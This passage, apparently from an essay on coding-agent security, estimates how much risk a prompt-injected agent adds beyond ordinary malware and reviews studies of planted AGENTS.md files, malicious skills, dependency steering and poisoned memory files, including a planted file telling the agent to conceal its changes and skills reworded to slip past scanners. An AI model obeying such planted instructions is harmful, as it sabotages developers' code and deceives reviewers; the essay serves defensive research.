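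These comparisons treat every success as equally costly, but a false commit message can also delay the repair. In an earlier example, the loss was $200 a day for either 10 or 30 days. Suppose that only the hijacked agent can write a convincing false message, so its attack causes losses for 30 days and the malware's for 10. The malware's expected loss is then 5.85% of $2,000, or $117. The agent's is 4.2% of $6,000, or $252, even though its attack succeeds less often.

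An attacker may also combine routes, as the Nx attacker did by running a script and the victims' agents together. A combination counts as another route, with its own chance of success. That chance may be lower than it seems, because a reviewer who catches one harmful change will probably look for more.

### The facts that would decide the Codex dispute

Changing one or two figures in the example can make the added risk disappear:

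| Situation | Best route without the agent | Hijacked agent | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library can reach an outside model | 5.85% | 10.5% | 4.65 points |
| The same, but reviewers ignore the summary | 5.85% | 4.2% | 0 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent obeys only 30% of the time | 5.85% | 5.25% | 0 |
| The library has no network connection | 2% | 10.5% | 8.5 points |
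| No network connection, and reviewers ignore the summary | 2% | 4.2% | 2.2 points |

OpenAI's answer to NVIDIA relied on inference APIs, so the added risk depends mostly on whether the attacker's code can reach one. If it can, the agent adds risk in this example only if it obeys more than a third of the time, or if the false summary raises the reviewers' miss rate above about 14%. If it can't, even an agent that obeys 12% of the time adds risk.

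The added risk depends just as much on the kind of harm. The library alone had a nearly 100% chance of causing NVIDIA's five-minute pause, so the agent could hardly have raised that chance.

NVIDIA's account gives no figure for any of the three probabilities in the formula, so OpenAI and NVIDIA could agree on every fact in the account and still reach different conclusions about the risk.

### The missing experiment

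An experiment to settle this would put the same malicious library, with the same permissions, into copies of the same private projects. A developer or an agent would then do an ordinary task, such as adding the delivery option, under one of six conditions:

| Who does the task | The library is offline | The library can call an outside model |
|---|---|---|
| A developer without an agent | Fixed script | Script or model-calling malware |
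| An agent that never receives the planted file | Fixed script | Script or model-calling malware |
| An agent that receives the planted file | Script or hijack | Any of the three routes |

The researchers would split each condition again, for a total of twelve groups. Half the reviewers in each condition would see the summary, and the other half would see only the diff.

The top and middle rows of the table are the two baselines described earlier. The shop would compare the bottom row with the top one when deciding whether to adopt an agent, while OpenAI would compare it with the middle one when deciding whether to fix Codex. Comparing the two columns would test OpenAI's point about inference APIs, and comparing the two groups of reviewers would show how much the false summary contributes.

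The experiment would need several kinds of task. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar grid of four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of extra instructions. They ran each of the 48 combinations 40 times, mainly with Codex and GPT-5.4, in projects where an attacker had hidden code that stole a secret. The theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, but in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug.

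The 45.5% also shows why a condition without an agent is necessary. For this task, Zhu and colleagues put the malicious code in a test file or called it from one. A developer who ran the tests herself would presumably have run the malicious code every time, so the agent may have made the theft less likely.

A fair comparison also requires the people playing the attacker to put the same effort into each route. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested AI agents that use a web browser and found that planted instructions with fixed wording succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the wording up to 64 times in response to the agent, the success rates rose to 31% to 95%. A team that spent a month refining its AGENTS.md file and an afternoon on its script would overstate the risk the agent adds.

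The reviewers should be working developers who see mostly harmless changes, because people who expect sabotage read more carefully. The researchers would also have to count how often reviewers reject harmless changes, since a reviewer who rejects everything never misses an attack.

The main outcome is whether a harmful change works and gets past review. Three others would show how much a success costs:

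- **Survival.** The researchers remove the library after a fixed number of days and check whether the harm continues.
- **Time to detection.** They record how long people take to notice the harm and trace it to the right change. If nobody has found it when the study ends, they record "more than 30 days", say, instead of dropping the case.
- **Cost.** They count the attacker's preparation time and model use, and the hours that reviewers and repairs take.

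To measure whether an attack's effects survive, a test must continue after the first task. *SkillHarm* (2026) does this for some of its attacks, which poison an agent's files during one task and count as successful only if the harm appears in a later one. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of planted instructions that last between sessions, cites a Cisco demonstration that began with code execution. The study reports that a malicious package changed Claude Code's memory files and a setting that takes effect whenever the user submits a prompt, and that these changes persisted across projects, sessions and reboots.

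Test conditions without a hijacked agent need the same follow-up as those with one. In the Nx attack, a plain script stole most of the secrets, and they remained useful to the attacker after the malicious package was gone. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the pages exposing them. Attackers then used leaked tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. The duration of damage counts towards marginal risk only if the hijacked agent's damage lasts longer than the damage a script could do.

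### How many runs it would take

If the true rates were those in the invented example, researchers would need about 125 complete attacks by each route to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the hijacked agent's 10.5% from the script's 2% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 540 by each route to distinguish the agent's rate from the malware's 5.85%. With too few runs, the result would resemble that of the novice trial in biology, which had only four or five successes in each group.

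Measuring the three parts separately would cost less. Software can run an agent thousands of times and check whether it obeyed and whether the changed program still works. Only the changes that pass those checks need human reviewers, and about 100 reviews in each group would usually be enough to tell a 25% miss rate from a 10% one. The reviewers must see changes that the agents produced, because changes written by the researchers might be easier or harder to spot.

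Repeated runs of one task are a poor substitute for more tasks. A thousand runs on the shop's code would give a precise figure for the shop but little information about other projects. Each task also needs more than one run, because the same agent may write secure code on one attempt and insecure code on the next. Using the same tasks for every route helps with both problems, since a hard task then affects all the routes alike.

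An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result. After 30 trials without a success, the true rate could be as high as 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

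The same limit applies when a defence never works. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested whether coding agents would refuse to install packages with known security flaws. It covered nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software around the model that carries out its commands. None of the nine refused in any of its 30 runs, but each could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 10%, or 11% by the paper's Wilson interval. These upper limits are slightly too low, because the 30 runs were ten packages tried three times each and so were not fully independent.

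In the invented example, 30 trials might be enough to assess the added risk from an attacker without a network connection. If the agent ignored the planted file every time, its true rate of obeying the file would probably be below 10%. The hijack would then succeed less than 1.75% of the time, which is less often than the script succeeds. But this result would hold only for the wording tested, and *BrowseSafe++* suggests that an attacker who kept revising the file might succeed much more often.

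### What existing measurements can fill in

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) is the closest existing study. It tested three combinations of agent and model on the same 36 programming tasks with and without a planted instruction file. The file presented removing safety checks as good engineering practice, and came in a mild version and a forceful one. Separate tests then checked whether the finished code was secure.

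The planted files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, which could be chance. The researchers compared 204 pairs of results, each pair from the same task, with and without a planted file. In 30 pairs, only one result was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one with the file.

This casts some doubt on the invented example's 70% chance that a hijacked agent's changes suit the project. An attacker who has never read the shop's code can't specify which line to change. He can offer general advice, as in this study, which may have no effect, or openly ask the agent to weaken the discount check, which it may refuse to do. But Santos de Moura and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, so they could have missed a modest effect.

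They also found that Claude Code named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it told the user it had left out safety checks because of an instruction in the project's file. A message like that would help a reviewer catch the change. NVIDIA's planted file included an instruction to keep quiet, and these files did not, so the disclosure rate might be lower in an attack like NVIDIA's.

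Other studies report much higher success rates, but for different attacks. In Bagmar and Saraf's study, the attacker can only edit a project's documentation, and changes the setup instructions so that an agent installs a package with the wrong name, from the wrong source or in an unsafe version. Bagmar and Saraf ran twelve such scenarios, most of them 10 or 30 times for each combination of model and harness.

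The agents caught nearly all obvious misspellings of package names but usually missed untrustworthy sources. The harness mattered as much as the model. In one scenario, the instructions pointed to a package server on the developer's own machine. Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the server was on the public internet, Sonnet 4.6 caught none of 10 attacks in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. A success rate reported for the model alone could therefore be badly wrong for the product that the developer uses.

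*Skill-Inject* and *Trust Me, Import This* both study attacks through skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that users download for their agents. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) paired 71 malicious instructions with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as encrypting the user's files and sending the password to a stranger. Agents carried these out in 8.5% of runs with Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

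Other instructions, such as backing up a file to an outside server, could be legitimate or harmful depending on context. For three of the models, an explicit warning that the action broke the rules reduced the average rate for these instructions from 46.8% to 26.1%. Schmotz and colleagues also found that attacks worked more often when the harmful part was in a separate script, partly because models ran the script without reading it. An attacker who already has code execution would gain nothing from this, because he can run the script himself.

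*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack called Dependency Steering, in which the attacker alters a skill so that the model's code will use a package the attacker controls. In most tests, the package had the invented name "awesome_request". With a plain instruction to prefer that package, five open models used it in 7% to 88% of answers to one set of programming requests. After the researchers used another AI model to improve the wording, the range was 35% to 100%. On popular questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, the range with the improved wording was 21% to 62%.

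Dependency Steering also shows that the parts of the formula affect one another. When Liu and colleagues reworded one skill to get past security scanners, the scanners rated it less suspicious, but the attack's success rate fell from about 90% to 65.5%. An analyst who combined the higher success rate from one test with the better concealment from the other would describe an attack that nobody had carried out. The models were fairly small, and the researchers examined only the code the models wrote, without installing the package.

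These rates do not measure marginal risk, even where they reach 100%. In Bagmar and Saraf's study and in Dependency Steering, the attacker aims to get his package onto the developer's machine, which gives him code execution. NVIDIA's attacker had code execution from the start, so he would gain almost nothing even if these attacks worked every time.

The rates are more relevant for an attacker who starts with only text, but they still need a baseline. Bagmar and Saraf had no human participants. If developers following the same instructions would have installed the same packages just as often, the agent added no risk. Dependency Steering comes closer to having a baseline, because a model would hardly ever choose a package called "awesome_request" without the altered skill. The skill therefore accounts for nearly all of the measured rate, though a developer might still notice the odd name before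 installing the package.

A hijack rate also does not reflect how many victims have an agent. About half the victims in the Nx attack had one of the AI tools that the malware looked for. If about half the victims in the invented example had an agent, and outside models were available, the attacker could hijack the agent on those machines and use his own malware on the rest. The agent would then add about 2.3 points on average across all the machines he reached, instead of 4.65.

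### What a fix is worth

The value of a fix is the expected loss from the attacker's best route before the fix, minus the expected loss from the best route after it. The attacker may switch routes, so a fix can be worth much less than the risk from the route it closes.

OpenAI could make AGENTS.md read-only, or it could have something other than the working agent write the summary. Suppose that with AGENTS.md protected, the attacker can still plant instructions in the output of the tests, but the agent obeys those only 20% of the time. An independent summary lowers the reviewers' miss rate from 25% to 10%. With the other figures unchanged, the attacker's best route succeeds this often:

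| Fix | With outside models available | Without a network connection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| AGENTS.md is read-only | 5.85% | 3.5% |
| Independent summary | 5.85% | 4.2% |
| Both | 5.85% | 2% |

When outside models are available, either protecting the file or using the independent summary removes 4.65 points of risk. Doing both removes no more, because the attacker switches to malware that calls its own model. Without a network connection, protecting the file removes 7 points and the independent summary removes 6.3. Together they remove 8.5 points, which is all the risk the agent had added, so a company that summed the two values would overestimate the reduction.

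The read-only rule would be less effective on an ordinary laptop, where a program running with the developer's permissions could undo it. An independent summary also shouldn't rely on the agent's own description or on comments in the code, since a comment alone apparently misled the model that wrote the summary in NVIDIA's test. It would be safer to remove comments before that model sees the change, or to use ordinary software to list the changed files and functions.

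Bagmar and Saraf built and tested a defense against the attacks they studied. Their program, about 400 lines long, intercepts an installation command before it runs and checks the package's name, source and version. It caught the attack in 10 of 11 scenarios. Its name and source checks also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages.

The value of such a program depends on what the agent already catches. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reliably caught the attack in ten of the same eleven scenarios without help, so the program would add protection only in the one it missed, which involved packages with known flaws. The Cursor editor's agent missed most attacks in seven scenarios, all of which the program catches. Bagmar and Saraf tested the program only on attacks they had designed it to stop, and an attacker who knew about it would look for an installation method that it doesn't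 check.
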